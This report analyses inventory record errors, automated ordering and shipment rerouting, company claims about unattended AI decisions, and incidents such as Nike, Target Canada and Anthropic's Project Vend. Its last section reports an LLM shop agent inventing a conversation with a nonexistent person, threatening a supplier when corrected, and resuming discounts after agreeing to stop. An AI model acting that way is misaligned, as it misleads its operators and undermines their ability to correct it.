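### How many records are wrong

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the errors, while differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, so a chain can't solve the problem by finding its most careless stores.

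*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same rate for about 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. The record was too high in 39.4% of cases and too low in 25.3%.

Many of these errors are harmless. It hardly matters if a store has 95 tins of beans and a record of 100, but a simple error rate counts this the same as an empty shelf. The direction of an error also matters, because a record that is too low leads to excess stock and one that is too high leads to shortages. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, found 47 uses of an error measure in 37 papers, but only nine showed the direction.

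The share of products with an empty shelf and a record above zero is a more useful figure for this failure. For *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (2023), DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues had students count about 500 products in each of ten stores of the drugstore chain dm. They found errors in 31% of the records, but only 0.4% to 2.0% of products per store had an empty shelf and a record above zero. That would be 40 to 200 products in a store with 10,000. Other chains may have more, because dm's staff already look for empty shelves and count products that have stopped selling.

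In the British stores, products with more stock and more frequent deliveries had larger errors. Products with 1% more stock on average had errors about 0.5% larger. Perishable products had errors about 6% larger than other products, after adjusting for sales, price and other factors. Promoted products had slightly smaller errors, which Rekik and colleagues attribute to closer attention from staff, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they measured errors as a percentage of stock.

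The study is little help in deciding how often to count stock. Its regression links a longer gap since the last count with smaller errors, the opposite of what one would expect. But all products in a store had the same gap, so this result depends on differences between just 11 stores.

### One counted store and an 11% lift

Rekik and colleagues also tested whether correcting the records raises sales. The retailer counted two similar convenience stores and, about six months later, counted one of them again. The researchers then compared sales of 5,657 products in both stores for two months before and two months after the second count. Their estimates imply these average sales per product:

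| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store with the second count | £3.96 | £3.67 | −£0.29 |
| Store without it | £4.21 | £3.52 | −£0.69 |

Sales fell in both stores, but by £0.40 less in the one where the retailer recounted the stock. This difference is the 11% store-wide lift, assuming that sales in both stores would otherwise have fallen by the same amount.

With one store on each side, that assumption is hard to check. If roadworks kept customers away from the second store, the count in the first would appear to have raised sales. Measuring thousands of products doesn't solve this, because roadworks would affect them all. The difference also grew from £0.33 in the first month to £0.55 in the second, although corrected records should be most accurate at the start. Rekik and colleagues suggest that the count may have disrupted the store at first, but sales at the two stores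 could also have been diverging for another reason.

A larger test found a smaller effect. RGIS reports that correcting stock records raised sales by 4–8% in a comparison of about 100 stores. RGIS sells stock counts, so it has an interest in this result. ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing* also lists RGIS among the funders of the group's research.

Rekik and colleagues attribute the whole sales lift to products whose records had shown too much stock. These gained £1.05 each on average, while the other products showed no clear change. This fits the idea that corrections restarted stalled orders. However, the equation printed in the paper doesn't compare these products with their own earlier sales. Suppose half the products always sell £4.50 and have records that are too high, while the other half always sell £3.50 and have correct records. The count has no effect on sales,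 but the equation compares both groups with the average of £4.00, so it gives a gain of £0.50 for the first and a loss of £0.50 for the second. Products that sell more do tend to have larger record errors, so some of the £1.05 may come from their higher normal sales. This problem doesn't affect the overall sales lift of 11%.

The comparison of perishable and other products does use earlier sales. Perishables gained £0.81 each and other products £0.20. But perishables also sold more than three times as much, so the relative gains were similar, at roughly 13% and 11%. The researchers' advice to count perishables more often still makes sense, because counting yoghurt takes about as long as counting soap and recovers more money. By the same logic, a store should also count fast-selling products that don't spoil more often.

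### Detecting an empty shelf from missing sales

Between full counts, a company can look for products that have stopped selling. If a product sells m units a day on average and each purchase is independent of the others, sales follow a Poisson model. The probability of selling nothing for n days is then:

P(no sales) = e^(−m × n)

A product that sells two units a day on average has about a 0.03% chance (e⁻⁸) of going four days without a sale. A product that sells one unit every ten days on average has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going 30 days without a sale.

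These figures aren't the chance that the shelf is full, which also depends on how common empty shelves are. Suppose 1% of products, a rate within dm's range, have had an empty shelf for the whole period:

| Per 10,000 products | Two sales a day, none for 4 days | One sale every ten days, none for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shelf | 100 | 100 |
| Stock on the shelf, no sales by chance | 3 | 493 |
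| Share of alerts that are right | 97% | 17% |

For the slow seller, 80 days without a sale would be as strong evidence as four days for the fast seller, because the probability depends only on m × n. The store would lose eight sales on average during either wait.

The 97% is too optimistic for many products, because real sales are often more irregular than a Poisson model allows. For example, one customer might buy six bottles, and then nobody buys any for days. DeHoratius and colleagues got better results from a more flexible model of demand. Under one such model, the negative binomial, a product with average sales of two a day and a variance of six has a 1.2% chance of going four days without a sale. Only about 45% of the alerts would then be right.

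The average also has to be calculated from sales before the gap, because a fourth week without sales will look normal against a forecast that has already adjusted to the first three.

### Which products to count by hand

A count takes only a few minutes, so even an alert with a 17% chance of being right can be worth checking. The company can rank products by the loss it expects from each day of waiting:

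expected daily loss = chance the shelf is empty × normal daily sales × margin

With a margin of €2 and the Poisson figures, this is about €3.90 for the fast seller and €0.03 for the slow one. If a count costs €0.50, checking the fast seller pays for itself within a day, while checking the slow one pays for itself in about 15 days. Staff should check the fast seller that morning and can leave the slow one until they are next working at that shelf.

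The software should ask for a count rather than correct the record itself. Kang and Gershwin simulated a rule that sets the record to zero after any day without sales. The rule worked for a product that sells 10 units a day, but they warn that it would cause stores to overstock slow sellers. In the example above, 83% of such corrections to slow sellers would be wrong, and the store would order goods it already had.

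DeHoratius and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing which products to count at dm. Counting the 4% of products with the lowest recorded stock found 42% of the hidden empty shelves, compared with about 4% for a random choice. A statistical model that updates the probability of each stock level after every day's sales found 39%, but the difference was not significant. Two simple rules based on missing sales did much worse, possibly because dm's existing checks had already caught many of those cases.

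A low stock record is a good clue to an empty shelf because only a few units need to be missing. But counting the products with the lowest records first would put the 12 bottles of shampoo behind every product with a record below 12, so a store should also look for a lack of sales. For the broader goal of finding wrong records of any kind, the lowest-stock rule did worse than chance, and counting the products with the most sales since their last count worked better.

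Counting can introduce errors too. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, which found that the procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused about 80% of them. It is therefore sensible to have a second person confirm any large correction.

### Wrong data about shipments

Rerouting software also relies on records that can be wrong, and a spending limit doesn't detect these errors either. Suppose a ship last reported its position 10 hours ago, when it was 360 nautical miles from port and travelling at 18 knots. The software expects it to arrive 10 hours from now and books a place for one container on a train that leaves four hours after that. But the ship slowed to 12 knots just after the report, so it will take another 20 hours. The booking is cheap and the carrier is on the permitted list, but the train will leave six hours before the container arrives.

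Limiting the age of the data would help, as would calculating a range of arrival times. If the software allowed for speeds between 12 and 18 knots, it would calculate that the ship will arrive in 10 to 20 hours. The train leaves in 14 hours, so the software should search for a later one or refer the choice to a planner.

The closest equivalent of phantom inventory is a shipment whose reports have stopped. Without a delay signal, nothing triggers a reroute, and the last estimate stays on the screen. A company can look for missing reports much as it looks for missing sales. An hour without a report may deserve a call to the driver if a truck normally reports every 15 minutes, but it means much less for a ship that often goes hours without reporting.

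Missing data can make a forbidden route look acceptable. If the dangerous-goods field for a container of lithium batteries is blank, software that excludes shipments marked "dangerous" would let the container through, perhaps to a carrier that isn't allowed to carry it. The software should hold the shipment until somebody checks, as it should when a carrier certificate is missing, though this wouldn't catch a container wrongly marked "not dangerous".

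Measured error rates are much harder to find for shipment records than for stock, and the retail figures can't be used to estimate them. A company can measure its own rates by saving the data behind each reroute and later comparing it with the cargo documents and the actual arrival. If 300 random checks found six wrong dangerous-goods entries, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The company should check arrival estimates separately by carrier and by how far ahead they were made, because an estimate made an hour before arrival will usually be more accurate than one made a week before.

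### How often automatic ordering causes the loss

Audits measure how accurate stock records are on the day of the count. They don't show when a record went wrong or whether the error changed an order. A rise in sales after an audit doesn't prove that errors had changed orders. In the British study, for example, a team tidied the store before the count and put misplaced goods back, which could have raised sales even if every order had been right.

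Staff can learn more if they also look up the reorder point and open orders for each product they count. Suppose they find 100 products whose records are too high:

| What staff find | Products | Effect of the wrong record on ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Stock still on the shelf | 70 | None so far, or a late order |
| Empty shelf, order on the way | 18 | Perhaps a late order |
| Empty shelf, record at or below the reorder point, supplier has no stock | 4 | Perhaps a late order, but the supplier is now the obstacle |
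| Empty shelf, record above the reorder point, nothing on order | 8 | No order |

Only in the last eight cases did the wrong record clearly stop the software from ordering, and even these don't show that a person would have done better. A buyer at head office who saw the same 12 bottles on a screen would also have ordered nothing, while a store manager who walked past the shelf might have noticed the gap. To find out how much automatic ordering adds to the problem, a chain would have to randomly assign stores to automatic or manual ordering and count the empty shelves in each group.

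## What companies and surveys report about systems in use

Several large companies say that their software orders stock or manages shipments without a person approving each decision. Most public information about this comes from the companies, their software suppliers and former employees. None of the accounts below gives a spending cap, and few explain how a decision reaches a person.

### Amazon's managers lose control of their orders

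Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel" programme is the best-documented case of managers losing routine control. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how it began. Amazon's vendor managers traditionally decided how much of a brand's stock each warehouse should hold, agreed the price with the brand and placed the orders. In 2012, senior executives began to ask whether software could do this. Ralf Herbrich, the new director of machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products and failed for those that sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the managers' actual figures.

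Amazon then handed control to the software in steps. At first, managers saw its predictions in their ordering tools and made their own decisions. From 2015, they were supposed to let the software decide. Senior executives set high targets for the share of work that software should do alone and discouraged manual changes. The software could place orders without permission, but some manual changes needed approval from a category manager, who ran a large part of the business.

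*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), a Bloomberg report that relies partly on unnamed employees, says that managers could at first simply raise an order when a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign. Later, anyone who changed an order had to justify it, and the pressure to automate made managers reluctant to try.

Discouraging changes makes sense if most of them do harm, as the car-parts merchants' overrides did on average. But a campaign that the software doesn't know about is one of the best reasons to change an order. If the campaign will sell an extra 1,000 units at a margin of €3 each, a larger order would earn the company €3,000. The manager, though, would have to write a justification and worsen the team's automation figures, so some managers won't mention the campaign. It would be better to let them enter it in the forecast without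 counting this as an override.

The targets also make the share of untouched orders a poor measure of the software's quality, since managers can raise it by giving up.

Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, recalled that managers could no longer decide what to order for big holidays. She also told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model". Neither account includes figures on profit or stockouts to support this, and Amazon's published trials compared its software with another algorithm rather than with managers.

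Amazon (2020) acknowledged the programme on its site and said its purpose was to automate tasks so that people could build new products. People continued to correct the software's data. According to TheWrap, Herbrich ordered the review that traced a poor forecast for white socks to misspelt colour names. These accounts describe Amazon in or before 2020, so they are weak evidence about the company's current limits.

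### Walmart's orders, transfers and delivery routes

Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents E-Commerce Saves Costs at Walmart, General Mills* that an autonomous agent manages inventory across Walmart's US stores and that nobody has to approve its individual decisions. Cross cites no statement by Walmart and links only to the company's home page.

Walmart's own executives have been more careful in their claims. Indira Uppuluri, who heads the company's supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that its systems can correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". For instance, forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules if demand surges. The quoted phrase may mean nobody sees the orders, but it would also be true if a buyer approved the 50 largest ones every morning. Uppuluri added that Walmart tries new models at a small scale first and tests strategies on a digital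 copy of its network.

In Mexico, Walmart uses a system it calls Self-Healing Inventory. Walmart (2025) says that when one store has too much stock, the system automatically redirects supply to stores that need it, and that this has saved more than $55 million. The company doesn't state the period the savings cover, the limits on a transfer, or whether a store manager can stop one. It is also unclear whether the system redirects goods already on a truck, which would make it rerouting, or only changes the next delivery.

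The $55 million is hard to interpret without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the system spends €100 to move yoghurt worth €1,000 from a store that can't sell it to one that can. If the first store would have thrown the yoghurt away, the saving is €900. If the store's manager would have sold 70% of it at half price, for €350, the saving is €550. If a planner would have ordered the same transfer a few hours later, the software has saved little except the planner's time.

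Walmart reroutes local deliveries automatically. It describes a group of software agents that continuously choose routes and assign drivers, and that adjust when traffic changes or a new order comes in nearby. This is probably the clearest account of rerouting in use, though Walmart doesn't mention any limits on the agents. A poor choice here might delay a driver by 20 minutes. Other companies can learn little from this example about how similar software would handle a container of machine parts, where rerouting means paying for a truck and informing customs.

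Walmart describes its other transport systems more as planning tools. According to Uppuluri, AI shows the company where to send imports when a storm or congestion in the Panama Canal blocks the usual route, which sounds like advice to a planner. INFORMS's *Walmart A Grocery Case Study* credits a truckload-planning system with saving $75 million in fiscal 2023 by avoiding extra miles and loads, but the savings don't show whether planners approved the plans.

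Information on grocery chains is even scarcer. BJ's Wholesale Club, an American warehouse chain that sells groceries, uses AI for store replenishment. TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026) reports the explanation its chief executive, Bob Eddy, gave at a trade show. Planners find it very hard to model a store with annual sales of $40 million alongside one with $200 million, he said, but "AI does it in 10 seconds." That is the time it takes to make a plan, and Eddy didn't say who approves it or how large an order may be. The supermarket override studies are much better evidence on who approves orders.

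Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that retailers are beginning to use newer kinds of AI to decide what to order, and that some suppliers of these tools are still in the early days of working with American retailers.

### Two versions of the same 70%

The food manufacturer General Mills uses software from Palantir to improve its shipping plans. The software checks orders against costs and available capacity, then recommends changes. Palantir's *Building an Intelligent AI-Driven Supply Chain* reports that "a human-in-the-loop" accepts more than 70% of these recommendations. In Procurement Magazine's *General Mills*, the company's supply chain chief, Paul Gallagher, gives the same share but says the recommendations are "now automatically accepted".

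If a person accepts each recommendation, this is approval of each decision, but if the software accepts them, it is review by exception or after-the-fact monitoring. The company may have moved from one to the other between the two statements, or one statement may be loosely worded. A company could also raise the figure without improving the software, by letting each recommendation take effect after an hour unless somebody objects.

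According to Gallagher, the software also assesses 3,000 orders a day and produces up to 400 recommendations. If 70% of these are accepted, there are at most 280 changes a day, affecting about 9% of orders if each change concerns a different order. Palantir's document reports savings of $40,000 a day from part of the network, which would average about $143 for each of 280 accepted changes.

That isn't enough to decide whether a person should review the changes. The review calculation also depends on the loss from a wrong change, such as the penalty for a late delivery to a supermarket, and General Mills hasn't published that figure. It also hasn't explained what happens to the other 30%.

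Later reports describe larger savings but give no more detail on oversight. According to CIO Dive, executives told investors that AI models assess more than 5,000 daily shipments from plants to warehouses and have saved over $20 million since fiscal 2024. Cross attributes this sum to "a single AI agent", a description that CIO Dive doesn't use. Gallagher told Consumer Goods Technology that working through orders to build truckloads used to take 18 hours and now takes less than 30 minutes.

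### A freight broker's agents

C.H. Robinson arranges for carriers to move other companies' goods. Its agents for missed pickups come closest to automatic rebooking. They handle shipments that share a truck with goods from up to 20 other companies, so one missed pickup can delay many shipments.

According to a January 2026 press release from C.H. Robinson, employees used to check carriers' websites and make phone calls. If they couldn't find out what had happened, they rebooked the shipment and the carrier sent another truck, often for goods that still weren't ready or that another driver had already collected. Now one agent phones the carrier and a second decides what to do next. In a diagram in C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI* (2026), either the system records the tracking information or the case goes to a person for "exception management". The slides don't specify which answers send a case to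 a person.

The company says that it has automated 95% of these checks, which saves over 350 hours of work a day, and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%. It doesn't give dates or a comparison group for the 42%. Even if the figure is right, much of the gain may come from the phone calls and not from the agent's decisions. An employee who learned that a driver had collected the goods at 12:03 wouldn't have sent a second truck either. In the release, the company doesn't say whether the agent may book a replacement truck itself, or at what price. FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* gives the same figures, but they come from the company and aren't independent confirmation.

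In May 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that its technology was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments", from order creation through routing and exceptions to payment. In a 4PL (fourth-party logistics) contract, a customer hires another company to run its whole transport operation. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* attributes the figure to Jordan Kass, who heads the division that serves these customers, and reports that the company's main trucking brokerage doesn't use the tools yet. The 92% therefore doesn't apply to all of the 37 million shipments that C.H. Robinson manages each year.

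It also depends on what counts as handling a shipment autonomously. Suppose each shipment involves 20 decisions. If the software makes each decision without a person 99% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of shipments go through without a person. To reach 92%, the software would have to make each decision alone about 99.6% of the time. But 92% is much easier to reach if a shipment still counts when an employee steps in once or twice. C.H. Robinson hasn't published its definition.

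In October 2025, C.H. Robinson (2025) claimed that its systems "reroute freight before delays occur", but gave no example or count. When the company introduced the same systems nine months earlier, it described more modest uses, such as tracking shipments, processing documents and auditing invoices, and left complex problems to people (C.H. Robinson, 2025).

According to C.H. Robinson's slides, account teams create and maintain the model that picks delivery appointments for each location, and they set the pricing strategy that the quoting agent follows. The company is moving more slowly in international shipping. In October 2026, it reported that agents for ocean bookings had started work in China in August and should be live worldwide in early 2027. Its chief technology officer, Mike Neill, said there was "more work to do" before they could handle every step. Customs brokers still check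 and validate the documents. When a disruption occurs, the company promises only that customers can evaluate a new route more quickly, so the customer apparently still makes the choice.

### The ship that reroutes itself

Some of the most striking descriptions of automatic rerouting are probably hypothetical examples. PYMNTS, a news site about payments and commerce, describes a vessel in the Red Sea that detects a security risk and reroutes itself around the Cape of Good Hope. It then reallocates stock and renegotiates deliveries with customers, all within minutes and without human involvement. The description names no ship, operator or software, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a deployed system. It is also implausible that one system would do all this, because a container ship usually carries goods for many owners, and its operator has no right to reallocate them.

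KESQ's *The rise of agentic AI in supply chains* (2026) describes similar scenes, including one in which software finds a route around a storm without hours of manual review. The article comes from AMS Fulfillment, which stores and ships goods for other companies, and gives no indication of where this happened. Both articles use the present tense, so a reader can easily mistake a product idea for a report of actual use.

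### A medical shipper that holds back

Mercury transports biological samples, diagnostic kits and temperature-controlled medical devices. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the company had made its AI chatbot, which answers questions from logistics coordinators, more reliable by narrowing what it may do. The first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones, so Mercury removed its access to the company's wider data and rebuilt it on current documents that staff had verified. Such limits on data access are less common than spending caps.

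Medow doesn't plan to let AI act alone when a problem involves many parties and difficult judgements. His example is a delayed flight from Boston to London, when somebody has to look for other carriers, weigh the options for the customer, inform the customs broker and tell the recipient. Of AI handling this alone, he said, "I can't see that in the near future." Each step might be easy to automate separately, but a mistake in the first one reaches three other parties before anyone can undo it, and biological samples may not survive a second attempt.

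Two software suppliers in the same article explain such caution differently. David Vallejo of SAP thinks the technology is probably ahead of customers' trust. He said companies let software run "lights out" for many low-impact decisions but want a person to approve those that involve several companies or affect promises to customers. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder attributes the caution more to the software's limits. He said it reliably automates structured tasks such as loading and routing trucks, but agents are limited when conditions depart from what their developers planned for.

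This disagreement affects what a company should do next. If trust is the obstacle, a few months of good proposals should remove it. If Burchett is right, a few calm months prove little, because the trouble starts with the first unusual disruption. A company that ships medical goods should probably side with Burchett until it has tested its own software on past disruptions, because Vallejo sells the technology and a disruption is by definition a departure from the plan.

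### Limits and results side by side

| Company and decision | Limits disclosed | Route to a person | Result claimed | Who measured it, and against what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: forecasts and orders | None | Managers can change some orders if they justify it or get approval | "A better model" | A former manager's opinion; no figures |
| Walmart, US: replenishment schedules | None | No "constant" intervention, otherwise unclear | No figure | No measurement given |
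| Walmart, Mexico: moving surplus stock | None | Not described | More than $55 million saved | Walmart; no baseline or period |
| Walmart: local routes and drivers | None | Not described | No figure | No measurement given |
| BJ's: store replenishment | None | Not described | Plans in 10 seconds | Chief executive, compared with planners; no test described |
| General Mills: changes to shipping plans | Cost and capacity constraints, but no cap | A person accepts them, or nobody does | $40,000 saved a day | General Mills; no baseline |
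| C.H. Robinson: next step after a missed pickup | None | Some cases go to "exception management" | 42% fewer unnecessary return trips | C.H. Robinson; no dates or comparison group |
| C.H. Robinson: 4PL shipments | Each customer's procedures, but no figures | Not described | 92% handled "autonomously" | C.H. Robinson's own count; no definition |
| Mercury: answers to coordinators | Verified current documents only | Coordinators make the decisions | More reliable answers | Chief executive, compared with the first version |

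Companies have reasons not to publish a cap. A supplier who knows that orders under €5,000 get no review could send invoices for €4,900. But most of these companies don't describe their kinds of limits or their escalation routes either, which they could do without disclosing the amounts.

### What surveys ask

The available surveys mostly measure something other than how common unattended decisions are. KESQ cites a survey by the consultancy PwC on the use of AI against disruptions. tedarikzinciri-news (2026), a supply chain news site, summarises a survey done for RELEX, which sells planning software to retailers. Gartner, a research and advisory company, ran two others. Gartner (2026) reported one in May, and IT Supply Chain's *Gartner Says Chief Supply Chain Officers Must Shift to an Autonomous Business* describes the other.

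| Sponsor and date | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2025 | Size not given by KESQ | Use of AI to anticipate and reduce disruptions | 53% use it, 31% are testing it |
| RELEX, January 2026 | 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains | Trust in AI to make decisions "completely independently" | 10% |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 140 senior supply chain leaders | Immediate, transformational redesign of processes | 17% |
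| Gartner, March to November 2025 | 469 chief executives and senior leaders | Belief that "autonomous business" will be the dominant form by 2030 | 8 in 10 |

The 53% and the 10% are consistent, because a company can use AI to predict which containers will be late and still have a planner decide every reroute.

The 10% also doesn't measure how many firms allow unattended decisions. A manager whose software places orders of up to €2,000 without approval might still say that AI shouldn't decide completely independently, because the software works within a limit. Unattended ordering within limits could therefore be much more common than 10%. In the same survey, 47% of respondents were using AI for inventory and supply optimisation or planning to, but this doesn't show how common unattended ordering is, because the figure combines current and planned use and leaves out who approves the orders.

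Survey questions about AI also miss the oldest kind of unattended ordering, the plain reorder-point rule. A company that lets such a rule place orders without human approval might answer that it doesn't use AI, while a company whose buyers read AI forecasts and then place every order by hand would answer that it does.

The samples add some uncertainty. In Gartner's survey, 17% of the 140 leaders is about 24 people. Even if Gartner had drawn the leaders at random, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 24%. People who answer surveys about AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. A better survey would ask for facts that respondents can look up, such as the largest order the software can send without a person seeing it, and how many orders it sent that way last month.

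### Forecasts

Predictions about unattended decisions often circulate alongside these surveys and are easy to mistake for descriptions of current practice. In March, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. PYMNTS gives a projection that 45% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will adopt AI agents to coordinate their supply chains by 2029.

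Gartner's forecast could come true without much change in who handles serious disruptions. Suppose a company has 1,000 disruptions a year, and in 600 of them a truck runs an hour late and needs a new unloading slot. Software that rebooks those slots would resolve 60% of disruptions without a person, even if planners still handled every strike and port closure.

Gieger and Metzger cite a Gartner forecast that spending on supply chain software with agent features will nearly double every year, from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. But companies pay for such software whether or not they switch the agents on, so spending is a poor guide to how many decisions the agents make. The same article cites McKinsey's estimate that AI agents could cut the cost of goods sold by 4–7%, which is a projection rather than a measured result.

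McDaniel (2026), in *Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*, describes dozens of conversations at Gartner's two supply chain conferences. The executives he met expected autonomous business to dominate soon, but how they would get there was "anything but clear".

### Selective success and misleading percentages

Companies usually have more reason to announce savings from their ordering software than losses. Suppose 20 companies install such software and the true average saving is zero, but results vary by chance with a standard deviation of $10 million. About ten companies will see a gain. If only those ten publish, the average published saving will be about $8 million, even if all ten reports are honest.

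Investors add to the pressure. FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* (2026) reports that the company's share price rose 55.3% in 2025 and that AI was a key reason. C.H. Robinson's finance chief, Damon Lee, says in the article that many companies that use off-the-shelf AI will only add to their costs. He has an interest in saying so, since C.H. Robinson employs 450 engineers and data scientists to build its own. But if he is right, there are many disappointing projects that companies have not publicized.

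The percentage of decisions that software makes alone can mislead even when a company counts it correctly. Suppose software handles 92 of 100 shipments alone, and a mistake on any of these would cost €100. People handle the other eight, which are urgent or contain dangerous goods, and a mistake on any of those would cost €5,000. The software then handles 92% of the shipments but only €9,200 of the €49,200 at risk, or 19%. If people instead mostly deal with missing paperwork on cheap parcels, the software may handle nearly all of the money at risk.

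An outsider judging the software would need to know the value of the decisions that nobody saw, how many of them people later had to reverse, and the results for comparable orders or shipments that people handled.

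## Incident reports: what went wrong and who noticed

Companies seldom announce that their ordering software has lost money. Nike's problems became public through a profit warning, and the fullest account of the problems at Target Canada appeared a year after the company filed for bankruptcy. In the more recent cases, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let LLM agents run small shops as experiments and published many of the agents' mistakes.

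### Nike's five million pairs

In 2000, Nike started using demand-planning software from i2 to forecast how many pairs of each shoe customers would want. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reports that the software generated far too many orders that year. The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* reports that Nike made five million pairs of spring shoes it had no orders for, while popular models such as the Air Force One ran short or reached shops late.

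It isn't clear what limits applied, whether planners approved the quantities, or who at Nike noticed first. The factories had already made the shoes by the time investors found out in early 2001, when Nike cut its profit forecast for the quarter by about a third and warned that it could lose up to $100 million in sales.

Nike blamed i2's software, and i2 blamed the way Nike had customised it. Each had an obvious interest in blaming the other, and the Los Angeles Times reports that neither would specify what went wrong. A bad forecasting method would have produced the same unwanted shoes as a good method given bad data.

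Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, complained about what the company got for its $400 million. But according to Baseline, the i2 software cost about $40 million, and the rest went to other systems Nike was installing over five years.

CIO's *Nike Rebounds* reports that in spring 2001 Nike moved its short- and medium-range sneaker planning from the i2 planner to another system, but kept using i2 for clothing. The article argues that Nike had little need to predict demand from past sales because it gets retailers to commit to orders far in advance.

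Planners could also use those early commitments to check the software's plans. If shops have ordered 100,000 pairs of a style and the software plans 400,000, a planner should review the plan before it goes to the factory. The same check would flag a plan for 50,000 pairs, so it could have caught the shortages too.

### Target Canada's switch

The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and left the country in 2015. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* reports that the company was already struggling to move goods from its distribution centres to the shelves a month before the opening. The article appeared in Canadian Business, which interviewed close to 30 former employees.

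When a store ran out of a product, Target's software ordered more from the distribution centres. It relied on product data that staff had typed in under severe time pressure. PYMNTS reports that Target had about 75,000 products and needed dimensions for each in both imperial and metric units. It cites an estimate by the technology site ZDNet that about 70% of the data entered was wrong. Such errors can easily disrupt replenishment. If someone enters a box 30 centimetres wide as 30 inches, for example, the software will allow about two and a half times as much shelf width as the box needs.

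Target Canada's president, Tony Fisher, eventually shut off automatic replenishment. Store employees then had to walk the floor and check each shelf, which Canadian Business describes as laborious and full of errors. They could keep the stores supplied this way, but not well. If a store carries 30,000 products and each check takes ten seconds, one round of the shelves takes about 83 hours. The company turned the software back on later that year.

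A small group of employees also discovered why some products appeared to be in stock at headquarters but were missing from the stores. Some of the analysts responsible for replenishment had deliberately turned it off for those products. The company judged analysts by the percentage of their products in stock, and a vice-president phoned those with low figures. Turning replenishment off stopped the missing products from lowering an analyst's figure.

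Suppose an analyst has 1,000 products and 100 of them have run out, so the in-stock rate is 90%. If the analyst turns off replenishment for 80 of the missing products, the rate rises to about 98%, whether the system counts those 80 as in stock or leaves them out of the calculation. But the software no longer reorders those 80 products, even though they have run out.

As with phantom inventory, there was no order for a cap to block or an override log to record. Target could have recorded every use of the switch, required a second person's approval, and turned replenishment back on automatically after a few days. It could also have judged analysts by shelf counts, which they couldn't change from a desk.

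Fortune (2015) calls the expansion a $7 billion misadventure. Nobody can say how much of that came from replenishment, because Target had also planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013 and its checkout system was faulty. The account of the switch also relies on the memories of former employees, who may prefer to remember other departments' mistakes.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic let an LLM agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent chose the products, set prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

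The agent's instructions stated that the machine held about 10 products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each, and that the agent shouldn't order "excessively larger" amounts. Anthropic mentions no software that enforced this limit, so the agent had to interpret "excessively" for itself.

The agent handled routine restocking fairly well, keeping track of its stock and ordering more when it ran low. The biggest loss came from metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid.

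The stock limit couldn't have prevented such a loss. If the agent buys 20 cubes at $50 each and sells them at $40, it stays under the limit of 30 and loses $200. A rule that blocks sales below cost would have worked better.

Anthropic's employees noticed many of the mistakes because they were also the customers. One pointed out that the agent was giving a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also made up a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist, and when an Andon Labs employee corrected it, it threatened to look for another restocking service. Correcting the agent by message evidently had no lasting effect, so a company would need to change the agent's permissions or the records it works from.

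Anthropic attributes many of the errors to missing tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to please. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the first phase didn't compare different tools or differently trained models. The shop lost money, but it was only the size of a small fridge, so it couldn't lose very much.

### New limits and a second agent

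Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes newer models and several changes:

- The stock system always showed what the agent had paid for each item.
- The agent could collect a customer's payment before ordering.
- It had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- A second agent, acting as chief executive, set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

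The agent still had no way to pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Weeks with a loss became rare, but it is hard to know which change caused this, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout and its employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic believes that forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes.

The second agent was a poor reviewer. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as the first and shared many of its blind spots. In the review calculation, such a reviewer has a low chance of catching the errors that the first agent is likely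 to make.

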